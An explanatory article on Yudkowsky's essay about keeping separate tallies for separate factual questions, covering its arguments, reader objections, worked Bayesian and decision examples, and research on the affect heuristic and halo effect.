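# "The Scales of Justice, the Notebook of Rationality": keeping separate tallies for separate questions

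## What does the essay argue?

*The Scales of Justice, the Notebook of Rationality* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He posted it on 13 March 2007. The essay argues that when people hear arguments for and against something, they tend to make the mistake of adding every fact to one running total, even when the facts answer different questions. Yudkowsky thinks this habit leads people to get some of the facts wrong, and he recommends writing the facts down separately. His examples are a nuclear reactor and a murder.

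The essay first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson. It is now on LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of that blog in 2009. Readers call his posts from those years the Sequences, and an edited and rearranged version of them became the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The essay is third of ten in the book's "Politics and Rationality" group, between "Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided" and "Correspondence Bias", which is about the habit of explaining what people do by their character when their circumstances would explain it well enough. The essay takes about three minutes to read and relies on the two before it, so it makes more sense when read with them.

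### One reactor, two questions

The title refers to the scales that statues of Justice hold, on which whatever pulls one side down pushes the other up. This makes the score easy to track, but Yudkowsky thinks it usually distorts the matter badly. He says people use scales anyway because they treat discussion as a fight or a sport. In a game between two teams, a point against one is as good as a point for the other, and a spectator only has to remember the score. Audiences at debates keep a similar count for each speaker, then conclude that everything the winner said is true and everything the loser said is false. Few people would defend that inference if someone spelled it out, since a speaker can lose a debate and still be right on half the questions that came up.

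A single scale is one running total on which every fact counts for or against one side. Using one can make compatible facts seem to conflict. Suppose a person learns that a reactor design produces less nuclear waste than its competitors, but is also less stable and more likely to melt down if enough things fail at once. Yudkowsky argues that both facts can be true of the same reactor, whichever side of the debate cites them. They seem to conflict because the first looks like a point for the reactor and the second like a point against it.

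Yudkowsky makes the same point with nuclear reactors. Some designs are passively safe, meaning that the nuclear reaction stays under control even if the cooling systems around it break down. It doesn't follow that such a reactor makes less waste or cheaper electricity. These would all be good things, but they may have nothing else in common. Yudkowsky allows that some of the same design features might affect both waste and stability, but an estimate of the probability of a meltdown is still not an estimate of how much waste to expect per year.

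"The Scales of Justice, the Notebook of Rationality" distinguishes policy questions, which are about what to do, from factual questions, which are about how things are or will be. Whether to build a reactor is a policy question, and the answer depends on several facts and how much one cares about each. How likely the reactor is to melt down is a factual question. A higher chance of meltdown does count against building the reactor, a point that had puzzled one reader on LessWrong. Low waste counts in favor of building it, but isn't evidence that the core is stable. The mistake is to let one fact change one's estimate of another just because both bear on the decision.

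Yudkowsky believes people do this, citing experiments that the psychologist Melissa Finucane and her colleagues published in 2000. In the comments he added that the slide also spoils the decision, because it counts one fact twice. Another reader worked out the arithmetic for someone who hears about the low waste, gives the reactor a point for it, and then adds a second point for the safety they have just imagined. When they learn that the reactor is unstable, they take one point away. The reactor still has a net score of one point, when one good fact and one bad fact of equal weight should have brought it to zero.

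Yudkowsky argues that scales suit a single factual question with exactly two possible answers. Either John Smith killed John Doe or he did not, so evidence that makes one answer more likely must make the other less likely. He takes this account of evidence from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, for whom evidence moves probability from one hypothesis to another. For anything more complicated, Yudkowsky writes, Justice should "relinquish her scales or relinquish her sword", and the better tool is a notebook for "all the facts that aren't on anyone's side".

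The essay doesn't say how to lay out the notebook. The natural way is to keep a separate tally for each question, with one heading for meltdown, another for waste and another for cost. Each fact goes under every question it is evidence about, and no others. Somebody still has to decide later how much waste is worth how much risk.

The mistake eventually got a name. LessWrong Wiki's *Scales of justice fallacy* defines it as deciding a complex issue with a simple two-sided scheme, in which each piece of evidence is filed under exactly one position. Facts on the same side then seem to support each other and facts on opposite sides seem to clash, even though the answer may depend on particular combinations of them. A second definition, in LessWrong's *Scales of Justice Fallacy*, uses the example of asking whether some feature of an organism comes from nature or nurture, when the true causal story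 might fit neither heading. Neither this case nor the reactor meets Yudkowsky's condition for using scales, but the example stretches his original point a little. The reactor involves two questions that people treat as one, while nature versus nurture is one question with more than two possible answers.

### Arguments as soldiers

Yudkowsky says people who confuse the question of nuclear waste with the question of meltdown treat facts like soldiers in a war, as if any soldier on one side could fight any soldier on the other. The comparison comes from his *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which opens the same group of essays in the book. That essay describes politics as an extension of war in which arguments are soldiers. Once people know which side they are on, he argues, they must support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to favour the enemy, because doing otherwise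 feels like betraying their own side.

He gives an evolutionary explanation, that being on the wrong side of an argument could get our ancestors killed. He treats this as obvious and offers no evidence, but the behaviour he describes is familiar. Scientists who weigh evidence calmly at work can start chanting slogans once there is a party position on the question. He therefore advises writers to keep contemporary politics out of examples that don't need it. He cites a textbook logic puzzle in which Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The example gives Republican students a reason to be annoyed before they get to the logic.

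"Arguments as soldiers" covers two habits that can occur separately. *Politics is the Mind-Killer* describes how loyalty can lead a person to attack an argument without asking whether it is sound. The reactor mistake doesn't require loyalty, since a person with no stake in nuclear power, hearing about the design for the first time, can let the good news about waste influence a guess about safety.

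Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, which means judging particular features of a thing, such as its risk, from an overall good or bad feeling about it. "Affect" is the sense of goodness or badness. According to Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, it arises quickly and automatically and need not be conscious. The halo effect is the tendency for a good or bad impression of one trait to influence judgments of other traits, as when people assume a good-looking stranger is also honest and clever.

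The *Scales* essay contains the words "affect heuristic" only in the title of the study it cites, and it never mentions the halo effect. Yudkowsky posted *The Affect Heuristic* and *The Halo Effect* eight months later, on 27 and 30 November 2007. In the second post, he describes the halo effect as the form the affect heuristic takes in social psychology.

### The shop that sells banned products

In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, published ten days before the *Scales* essay, Yudkowsky discussed Robin Hanson's proposal for shops that could sell products the government otherwise bans. Yudkowsky thought there were excellent arguments for the idea: individuals have a right to liberty, bureaucrats have career reasons to prohibit everything, and legislators are as biased as anybody else. He also said that some poor, honest, not very educated mother of five would go to one of these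 shops, buy "Dr. Snakeoil's Sulfuric Acid Drink" for her arthritis, and die. Some people took this as an argument for regulation. He says he was stating a fact that a sane person should accept whatever they think of the shops.

Yudkowsky slightly overstates the innocence of his remark. Anyone weighing the harms and benefits of opening the shops has to count a foreseeable death as a harm. But that death doesn't settle whether the harms outweigh the benefits, and mentioning it doesn't show which side the speaker takes. Yudkowsky told a commenter that he neither favoured regulation in this case nor really opposed it.

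On a simple question of fact, such as whether life on Earth arose by natural selection, Yudkowsky expects the evidence to strongly favour one answer, because the claim is either true or false. But there is no reason for the many consequences of an action to be all good or all bad, so a person who finds that every consideration favours their preferred policy should doubt their assessment.

Yudkowsky describes two ways people avoid acknowledging an unwelcome trade-off. They can change their view of the facts, for instance by supposing that regulators can learn to choose so well that regulation has no downside. Or they can change their moral judgment, and say that a customer who walks past a sign warning that the goods may kill her deserves what she gets. Yudkowsky would prefer someone to say that her death is horrible and undeserved, and that the shops will stay open anyway because of a cost-benefit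 calculation. He can't imagine a politician saying this, though he has some hope for economists.

Yudkowsky argues that people deny the drawbacks of policies they favour and the benefits of policies they oppose, and so come to think the overall balance is much more one-sided than it is. He warns just as firmly against assuming that it is wise to compromise between whichever two positions get the most airtime. A policy's benefits may outweigh its drawbacks, or the reverse, and if this were never so, nobody could choose between policies.

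*Policy Debates* and *Scales* are easy to confuse. *Policy Debates* argues that a good policy can have real drawbacks, and *Scales* argues that a drawback is not evidence against a separate benefit. Someone can accept the first claim and still reason in a way that conflicts with the second. A supporter of the reactor might admit that it could melt down, like it less as a result, and then raise her estimate of its waste too. She has honestly admitted a drawback, but her estimate of the waste is still wrong. Someone else might make the opposite mistake by estimating the deaths, the loss of liberty and the risk of overreach separately, then deciding that the customers who died deserved it and so counting no drawback to the shops.

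### Objections, and an extension to history

One reader of *Policy Debates* objected that the shop story puts all the harm on the buyer, whereas a driver who buys fake brake pads may run over a pedestrian. That is true and belongs in the notebook, but it doesn't change how to keep the notebook. Another commenter worried that if only one side of a public argument volunteers its weak points, the audience gets a skewed picture. Since most speakers don't volunteer them, listeners who guess a speaker's side from the facts he raises will usually guess right. This probably explains why people misheard Yudkowsky about the sulfuric acid. It is a reason for caution when speaking in public, but it has no bearing on what a person should privately believe.

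A more interesting objection is that the debates people encounter are a selected sample. Most conceivable policies are bad, and nobody debates them. One commenter's example was letting a sack of potatoes settle all future decisions. A proposal tends to become a debate when some people see merit in it and others see harm, which partly explains why debates have two sides. Yudkowsky's title is therefore true of debates but false of proposals in general, and nobody has to list advantages for a proposal that is plainly bad.

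Most of the argument holds despite this. Within a live debate, the selection gives an extra reason to expect real considerations on both sides, and so to distrust a list that has them on only one. A policy that wins by a wide margin is not a counterexample, because "one-sided" here means that every consideration points the same way. Selection also means that if a proposal has a glaring drawback and well-informed people still defend it, it probably has some benefit. The drawback is then weak evidence that a benefit exists, which is the reverse of what the scales metaphor implies.

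In August 2014 the philosopher Stefan Schubert applied the idea to history. He first gave a reason for Yudkowsky's contrast between facts and policies. Natural selection produced the things that biologists now count as evidence for it. Because these things have a common cause, each is evidence about the others, and we should expect them all to support the same conclusion. But even if lower taxes are the right policy, their rightness doesn't produce the arguments for them, so there is no similar reason to expect every argument to favor them.

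Schubert then turned to explanations that list several factors. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond attributes the start of farming in the Fertile Crescent to eight advantages of the region, including its large-seeded plants and its many big mammals that people could domesticate. Diamond mentions no disadvantages, so Schubert scored the region eight to nil on advantages against disadvantages, compared with perhaps five to three for the best region outside Eurasia. Since the start of farming didn't cause any of the eight, Schubert saw no obvious reason for them all to favour the same place. He suspected confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits a view one already holds, though he granted that some of the factors probably depend on each other.

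The suspicion is weaker for historical explanations than for policies. A historian explaining why something happened will naturally list what helped it along, and that list can leave out the obstacles without being false. Historians may also pick cases where many advantages happened to coincide, because those are striking. Schubert's best reply was a comparison with climate science. A serious account of global warming mentions global dimming, which has kept the planet cooler than it would otherwise be. Anyone who leaves it out will underestimate how strong the warming influences are.

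## When is a single scale the right tool?

Yudkowsky accepts a single scale for a factual question with exactly two possible answers, such as whether John Smith killed John Doe. The image of weighing evidence is almost literally correct for such a question. How much a piece of evidence should count depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding that evidence if Smith is guilty divided by the probability of finding it if he is innocent. A ratio above 1 favours guilt, and a ratio below 1 favours innocence. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't help answer the question, even if it sounds damning.

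The ratio acts on the odds, meaning the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a detective starts with odds of 1:4 (a probability of 20%) that Smith did it. An eyewitness saw Smith run from the house, and the detective thinks this testimony is 8 times more likely if Smith is guilty than if he is innocent. A friend gives Smith an alibi, which is half as likely if he is guilty. Another witness heard Smith threaten Doe, which is 3 times as likely if he is guilty. (The mix of evidence follows a murder case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, but the numbers are illustrative.) Multiplying 1/4 by 8, 1/2 and 3 gives odds of 3:1, or 75%.

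Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is how a scale combines weights. The statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing used this method to break German naval codes in the Second World War. In *Weight of Evidence*, Good gives that name to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and compares positive and negative weights to the weights in the two pans held by the goddess of justice. Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. Good thought one deciban was about the smallest difference in evidence that a person could notice. In these units, the detective starts at −6.0, adds 9.0 for the eyewitness, subtracts 3.0 for the alibi and adds 4.8 for the threat. The total is +4.8, which is again odds of 3:1.

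Simple addition like this works only if the pieces of evidence are independent given guilt, and also independent given innocence. If the detective supposes that Smith did it, hearing about the threat shouldn't change how likely the eyewitness report is, and the same must hold if she supposes he didn't. This condition probably fails if the two witnesses are brothers with a grudge against Smith. The detective can still add the weights, but she has to work out the weight of the threat given the eyewitness report. Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, points out that with this method, a piece of evidence adds no weight the second time it is used. He warns jurors not to hold it against the accused that he is on trial, because the evidence they are about to hear overlaps with the reasons he is there.

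Addition also fails when a question has three possible answers. In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory*, Jaynes imagines an inspector with a box of widgets that came from either an ordinary machine, which makes one widget in six defective, or a bad one, which makes one in three defective. Each defective widget adds about 3 decibans to the case for the bad machine, and each good one subtracts about 1. The inspector then tests fifty widgets, and all of them are defective. By simple addition, it is practically certain that the box came from a machine that makes only a third of its widgets defective, which nobody would believe.

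Jaynes fixes the problem by adding a third possibility, with a starting probability of one in a million, that something went badly wrong and 99% of the widgets are defective. The first seven defective widgets now count in favour of the bad machine, and each one after that counts against it. By the eleventh, this third possibility is more likely than not. How much a defective widget counts for or against the bad machine therefore depends on which other explanations are still plausible. You can still weigh any two of the three explanations on a single scale, but not all three. "Nature or nurture" has the same problem once some other causal story is possible.

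### Two questions make four combinations

The reactor example is difficult because it involves two questions. Suppose a design is either safe or unsafe and produces either low or high waste, which gives four combinations. To record her beliefs about a design, an engineer must give each combination a probability. The four probabilities must add up to 100%, so any three determine the fourth, and she needs three independent numbers.

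A running total is a single number, so it loses information. A stable design that makes a lot of waste scores one good point and one bad point, and so does an unstable design that makes very little. Both total zero, even though the designs have opposite strengths and weaknesses.

Separate tallies do much better, but two of them still don't give the chance that both claims are true. Say the engineer gives the design a 70% chance of being safe and a 50% chance of being low-waste. The chance that it is both could be anything from 20% to 50%, depending on how often safety and low waste go together. The essay says little about this combined chance, which is the subject of the best objection to the essay.

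### When low waste is evidence of safety

Nic Smith, commenting under the essay, suggested that people who hear that a reactor produces less waste and guess that it is safer may be using a sensible rule, because technologies tend to improve all round. It is reasonable to guess that a computer with a 2 GHz processor has more memory than one with a 300 MHz processor, since the faster machine is probably newer and newer machines have more memory. Reactors may be similar. Smith agreed that waste and safety need separate attention in practice, but he couldn't see how someone who knew nothing else could rationally give a different answer.

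This is correct but incomplete, as a hypothetical set of 100 reactor designs shows. Half the designs are new and half are old. New designs have a 0.8 probability of being low-waste and a 0.9 probability of being safe. For old designs, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.5. Among designs of the same age, waste and safety are independent.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| New, low waste | 36 | 4 |
| New, high waste | 9 | 1 |
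| Old, low waste | 5 | 5 |
| Old, high waste | 20 | 20 |

Seventy of the 100 designs are safe. Of the 50 that are low-waste, 41 are safe. So someone who learns only that a design is low-waste should raise the probability that it is safe from 0.70 to 0.82. Age is a common cause of both features, and low waste is evidence about safety only because it is evidence about age. If the person already knows that the design is new, the probability that it is safe is 0.9 whether its waste is low or high.

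A much later commenter, Plasma Ballin', agreed with Smith and extended the point. Designers working at the same time with the same technology have to make trade-offs, so between two reactors from the same year, the one with less waste may well be less safe. A small change to the table shows this. Suppose all 10 of the new high-waste designs are safe, but only 35 of the 40 new low-waste ones are. If someone knows a design is new, learning that it is low-waste now lowers the probability that it is safe from 90% to 87.5%. If they don't know its age, learning that it is low-waste still raises the probability from 70% to 80%.

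Other readers proposed other links between waste and safety. John Maxwell thought that a conscientious team would get both right, so low waste would be weak evidence of safety even among designs of the same age. Kingreaper first expected trade-offs to push waste and safety in opposite directions, then decided that designers who care about the environment would work on both. Nobody in the thread had data on real reactors, so it is hard to say who was right. But these are all claims about reactors and their builders that someone could check, whereas "both are good things" would support the same inference about any two good features of anything.

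Separate tallies can inform each other, but only if someone can state the link between them. In the notebook, the entry under "meltdown" might read "low-waste, so probably a newer design; newer designs are usually safer". Anyone who later learns the design's age will know which line to cross out.

### The decision still needs a total

Even the murder trial has to end in a decision, and the detective's 75% doesn't settle it. It may well justify more investigation, but few people would convict on it. Jaynes says that probability theory alone doesn't determine how likely something must be before we act on it, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In one version of his example, the inspector rejects a box as soon as it is more likely to be bad than good, but accepts one only when it is at least 95% likely to be good. Similarly, the scales can measure how likely Smith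 is to be guilty, but deciding whether to punish him also requires a view on how much worse it is to punish an innocent man than to free a guilty one.

The cryptographer Hal Finney made the more general objection that many decisions are go or no-go, which requires reducing all the considerations to a single number. He was right that this step is necessary. Yudkowsky didn't deny it, and replied with his point about counting one fact twice.

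The commenter bigjeff5's tally, in which a reactor ends up a point ahead when it should be level, shows how the double counting happens. The point for inferred safety may have been reasonable when the listener added it, if they were thinking of something like the age of the design. The mistake comes later, when a reliable report on stability should replace that guess and move the safety entry from +1 to −1, a drop of two points. The listener takes off only one, because a running total doesn't record where its points came from. Under separate headings, the guess and the report would appear side by side, and the conflict would be obvious. For people who don't keep headings, bigjeff5 recommended going back over the whole account after any surprise.

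Jonathan Falk asked why this should matter if it works in both directions. If low waste makes people imagine safety, then a risk of meltdown should make them imagine more waste, and multiplying every effect by ten wouldn't change a yes-or-no choice. Falk is correct in bigjeff5's example. With a second imagined point against the reactor, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1, which is zero, as it should be. But the errors cancel only if they are the same size and affect everything in the decision. Suppose the reactor's one advantage is low waste, worth 1 point, and its one drawback is a high price, worth 1.5 points, so it should lose by half a point. If the low waste also earns an imaginary point for safety, but the price has no such side effect, the reactor wins by half a point. Biophile answered Falk more simply, saying that some people want their beliefs to be accurate whether or not a decision depends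 on them.

A single total is therefore appropriate at the end, after each question has its own estimate. Keith Coffman, who thought the essay was too hard on scales, nearly agreed when he wrote that rational people would keep a notebook even if its contents would end up on a scale.

### One list of estimates, different weights

The total also depends on whose values go into it. Stuart Armstrong made this point in the comments, citing a paper on risk by Andrew Stirling, a technology policy researcher at the University of Sussex. As Armstrong describes the argument, a government or company usually estimates many risks, combines them by its own method, and announces only the result, when it should publish the whole list. Each group could then apply its own weights, or add an item the experts had left out, such as the project being an eyesore, and see what difference it made. Armstrong suggested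 that this list is what Rationality writes in her notebook.

In *Risk at a turning point?*, Stirling (1998) argues that involving the public makes risk analysis more rigorous as well as more legitimate. He cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which he takes to show that there is no definitive way to combine people's rankings into one ranking for society. In *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal*, a paper for Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, Stirling (2003) applies the same thinking to radioactive waste. A count of deaths, for instance, leaves out whether people chose to run the risk, whether the damage is reversible, and who suffers it.

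He also reproduces a comparison of 63 large studies that put a money value on the environmental and health damage from eight ways of making electricity. Estimates for any one technology differ by several orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlap so much that the studies don't establish which technology does the least harm. Stirling attributes this to different but equally reasonable assumptions about what to count and how much. Some of the spread could equally come from error or from studying different plants in different countries. Readers can't tell which from the single figures, which is a good reason to publish what went into them. Another commenter, tmercer, wanted people to publish their methods too, since most "facts" about a reactor nobody has built are estimates.

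Suppose two members of a planning committee, Ruth and Tom, have to choose between two designs, and they agree on all the estimates.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Waste per year | 10 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Chance of meltdown over the plant's life | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Ruth thinks each 1-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown is as bad as 2 tonnes of waste a year. She scores A at 10 + 6 = 16 and B at 20 + 2 = 22. Lower scores are better, so she chooses A. Tom thinks each 1-in-10,000 chance is as bad as 10 tonnes, so he scores A at 40 and B at 30, and chooses B. The two designs would tie if each chance were as bad as 5 tonnes. Both Ruth and Tom have the facts about the reactors right, but they disagree about whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of a meltdown is worse than 5 tonnes of waste a year.

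If Ruth and Tom announced only their totals, an onlooker might think one of them had the engineering wrong. With the list, they can also see which new facts would matter. If a better study halved the chance of meltdown for design A, Tom's score for it would fall to 25 and he would switch to A, which Ruth would choose either way.

Adding up scores like this assumes that a tonne of waste is equally bad at either plant. If a meltdown would scatter the waste stored on the site, having less waste matters more at the plant that is more likely to melt down, and the committee has to consider waste and meltdown risk together as well as separately.

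Some choices are indefensible even when the weights are left open. Stirling recommends sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. He notes that it can rule out options that no reasonable set of values supports. A third design with 25 tonnes of waste a year and a 4-in-10,000 chance of meltdown would lose to both A and B under Ruth's weights, Tom's, and those of anyone else who dislikes waste and meltdowns. The committee could reject it without resolving Ruth and Tom's disagreement.

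## Do people really merge separate questions?

People do merge separate questions to some extent, but the evidence is weaker than Yudkowsky's essay implies and concerns a different pair of questions. His only source is *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), in which Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tried to explain the inverse relationship, the finding that people who judge a technology riskier tend to judge it less beneficial.

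This is odd, because the risks and benefits of something are usually quite different. The benefit of roller blades is that they're fun, and a risk is that the wearer will collide with a car. Finucane and colleagues thought that risk and benefit probably rise together in the real world, since societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. They argued for this but didn't measure it.

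In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic, who later co-wrote the paper, had found that the inverse relationship was linked to people's general liking for an activity. People who liked it tended to rate its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. But the ratings could also oppose each other without any influence from feelings, if people asked about risk subtracted the benefits before answering and people asked about benefit subtracted the risks.

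### Twenty-three hazards against the clock

Finucane and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving people less time to do the subtraction. In their first study, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risk and benefit of 23 items, from bicycles to explosives, on seven-point scales. About half had no time limit. The others had 5.2 seconds per item, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

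For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two ratings were perfectly opposed, and 0 that they had no linear relationship. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks the figures were −0.71 and +0.07, and for nuclear power plants −0.30 and −0.07. Without time pressure, you could predict almost nothing about how beneficial a student thought nuclear power was from how risky they thought it was.

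The effect of time pressure looks smaller within each student's ratings. Excluding cigarettes and solar power, whose ratings were extreme, the average correlation within a student was −0.45 under pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Even without time pressure, students still tended to rate the riskier items as less beneficial. The pressure was also mild. Students under pressure took about 4.4 seconds per item and the others about 5.5, and it would be a little surprising if analysis happened mostly in that extra second. In his post on the affect heuristic, Yudkowsky wrote that time pressure "greatly increased" the inverse relationship, which fits the comparison across students much better than the one within them.

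### Reading about risk and changing your mind about benefit

The second study tested cause and effect more directly. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the student's group, the texts said that the risks were high, the risks were low, the benefits were high or the benefits were low. Students who read about risks also saw a note that the technologies had benefits, which the texts wouldn't discuss, and students who read about benefits saw a similar note about risks.

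The low-risk text on nuclear power described the industry's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text gave no new information about benefits. The four kinds of text for each of three technologies produced twelve averages for the rating that the text didn't discuss. Ten moved in the direction the researchers expected, and the two exceptions both came from low-benefit texts.

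Individual answers were much messier. In 331 of the 657 trials, about half, the text moved the rating it was about in the intended direction. In those 331, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. (The paper gives the number of students as both 213 and 219, but only 219 matches the group sizes and the number of trials.)

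People who rate something twice often give slightly different answers for no particular reason. If these changes are equally likely to go either way, about 23 of the 45 percentage points could also be noise. That leaves about 22% of the 331 trials, or roughly one in nine of all 657, in which the text worked and also seems to have shifted the other rating. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that merging appears in the average, while most people in the study didn't do it on any given question.

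The average effect is real, though. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second study with the original texts and 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They published their plans in advance and excluded anyone who guessed the hypothesis.

| What the text said | Rating the text didn't discuss | Average change, in points |
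|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The first three changes are in the predicted direction. The last should have been an increase, but judged risk barely changed and if anything fell, even though people rated the benefit lower after reading the text. Yudkowsky's post says that the 2000 result held "across the quadrants" (for all four kinds of text). It would be more accurate to say that it held for three of the four, as the two exceptions in the original study already suggested.

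Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of a low benefit may not provoke much feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. The wording of the texts makes the first explanation plausible. The high-risk text on nuclear power mentions Chernobyl, plutonium and nuclear weapons. The low-benefit text is unlikely to upset readers, since it explains that nuclear plants supply a small share of the country's electricity and that wind turbines or energy conservation could replace them.

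### Did anyone ask about meltdowns?

Yudkowsky writes that if you tell people a reactor design produces less waste, they will think it less likely to melt down. Neither the original study nor the replication tested this. Participants rated nuclear power in general, and nobody asked them for the probability of a meltdown. The high-risk text listed both radioactive waste and accidents as dangers, so the studies compared an overall risk that included waste and meltdowns with benefits such as not having to import oil.

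The sentence about waste and meltdown is a reasonable extrapolation. If reading about safety makes people think nuclear power is more useful, reading about waste could easily change their view of accidents, since waste and accidents seem more closely related than safety and usefulness. But that closer relation also makes it harder to call the inference a mistake. People who make it may be guessing, as Nic Smith did, that a low-waste design is a newer one.

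A simple, direct test would be to tell one group that a reactor design produces little waste and another that it produces a lot, then ask both for the percentage chance of a meltdown. Telling some people in each group when engineers designed the reactor would show how much of any difference came from guesses about its age. Yudkowsky's later post *The Halo Effect* more accurately describes the actual finding, which is that people who hear about the benefits of nuclear power are likely to rate its risks lower.

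### Other ways to get the same ratings

One commenter on the essay called the research "sloppy science" because of the word "beneficial". If asked how beneficial nuclear power is to society as a whole, the commenter would weigh the good against the bad and say whether it was worth using. On this reading, someone who learns that nuclear power is safer than they thought is right to rate it as more beneficial. Efendić and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". Time pressure doesn't rule this out, since people can misread a word quickly.

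Asking different people about risk and benefit doesn't rule out merging either. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) analysed ratings of 64 activities by 575 young Swedish adults. Some people rated only risk, some only benefit and some both. Across the activities' average ratings, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.85 when the same people rated both and −0.86 when different people did. The inverse relationship doesn't depend on seeing the two questions side by side, but a person who sees only the benefit question can still subtract the risks before answering.

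The choice of activities also affects the correlation. A smaller group of students who rated the same list put taking cocaine, smoking and shoplifting among the riskiest and least beneficial activities, and rated reading, resting and drinking water as safe and beneficial. People without any bias would also rate water as safer and better for you than cocaine, so a strong negative correlation across a list like this may mostly reflect which activities were chosen. The experiments that changed people's minds about one technology are better evidence, because the technology stayed the same.

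When people rate a single activity, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit can be quite weak. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a survey of unlawful file-sharing, found correlations of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for eBooks, which means that differences in perceived benefit accounted for about 2% and 4% of the variation in perceived risk, respectively.

Even when people merge the questions, feelings may not be the reason. Finucane and colleagues changed what people read and inferred that this changed how they felt. Efendić and colleagues say that neither study shows that feelings are the link, and that more deliberate reasoning could produce the same results. For example, a reader might think that a safe industry is probably well run, and so probably useful.

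Studies suggest that mood affects how much people merge separate questions, but they conflict on whether good or bad moods increase it. In the American half of the replication, the inverse relationship was somewhat stronger among people who said they felt pleasant, though few participants reported feeling bad. Forgas (2011), in *She just doesn't look like a philosopher...?*, asked 246 people to recall happy or sad events before forming an impression of someone. Good moods increased the halo effect and bad moods eliminated it. Earlier research that Efendić and colleagues cite, however, found that bad moods strengthened the inverse relationship.

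### The warm teacher and the cold teacher

Finucane and colleagues compared their results to the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike named in 1920. He believed that people were unable to keep their general opinion of someone out of their ratings of specific qualities. Correlations between ratings can't prove this, because pleasant people might really be better looking on average.

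In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published *The Halo Effect*, an experiment in which 118 University of Michigan students each watched one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who spoke English with a noticeable accent. Half saw him being warm and heard him say he enjoyed class discussion. The other half saw him being cold and heard him say he gave weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading.

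On an eight-point scale, students who saw the warm version rated his likability 5.48 on average, and those who saw the cold version rated it 3.18. Most of the warm group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but an overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

The instructor might have smiled more when he was being warm, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. A silent video can't show whether his accent changed, but these ratings strongly suggest that what he said affected how people thought he looked.

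This study is closer to Yudkowsky's reactor example than the studies of nuclear power are, because the students answered separate questions about particular features. They could also see the man's face, whereas a reader who has to guess how stable a reactor is from a description of its waste has much less to go on. Still, a student who dislikes a man may really find his accent more irritating, since that is partly a matter of taste, while the probability of a meltdown doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the reactor.

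Yudkowsky's post on the halo effect relies mostly on a summary by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. In one of Cialdini's examples, attractive candidates in Canada's 1974 federal election received more than two and a half times as many votes as unattractive ones. Several readers pointed out that this is a correlation, and that confident, capable candidates might also look more attractive. Yudkowsky similarly allowed that honesty and intelligence might be more closely connected in nature than looks and intelligence are.

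Psychologists who study workplace ratings call a real connection between traits "true halo" and one the rater invents "illusory halo". A review of that research, *Nature and consequences of halo error*, concluded that studies often failed to separate the two, and recommended that applied researchers temporarily stop using halo measures as outcomes. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotapes in which the real correlations between qualities varied widely, and they exaggerated the correlations only when the real ones were small. If the same is true of judgments about reactors, people are most likely to exaggerate the connection between waste and stability when the two are only weakly related, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

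### Can people learn to keep questions apart?

The evidence conflicts on whether thinking harder helps people keep the questions separate. Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 university students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Students who solved more of them showed a weaker inverse relationship between their judgments of risk and benefit. This barely held after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, and the sample was small.

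In *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021) expected the same pattern among 3,228 Swedes but found the opposite. They asked people about the harms and benefits of five technologies and about how much they enjoyed thinking. For vaccination, the correlation between perceived harm and benefit to humans was −0.60 among those who enjoyed thinking most and +0.34 among those who enjoyed it least. The other four technologies showed the same split.

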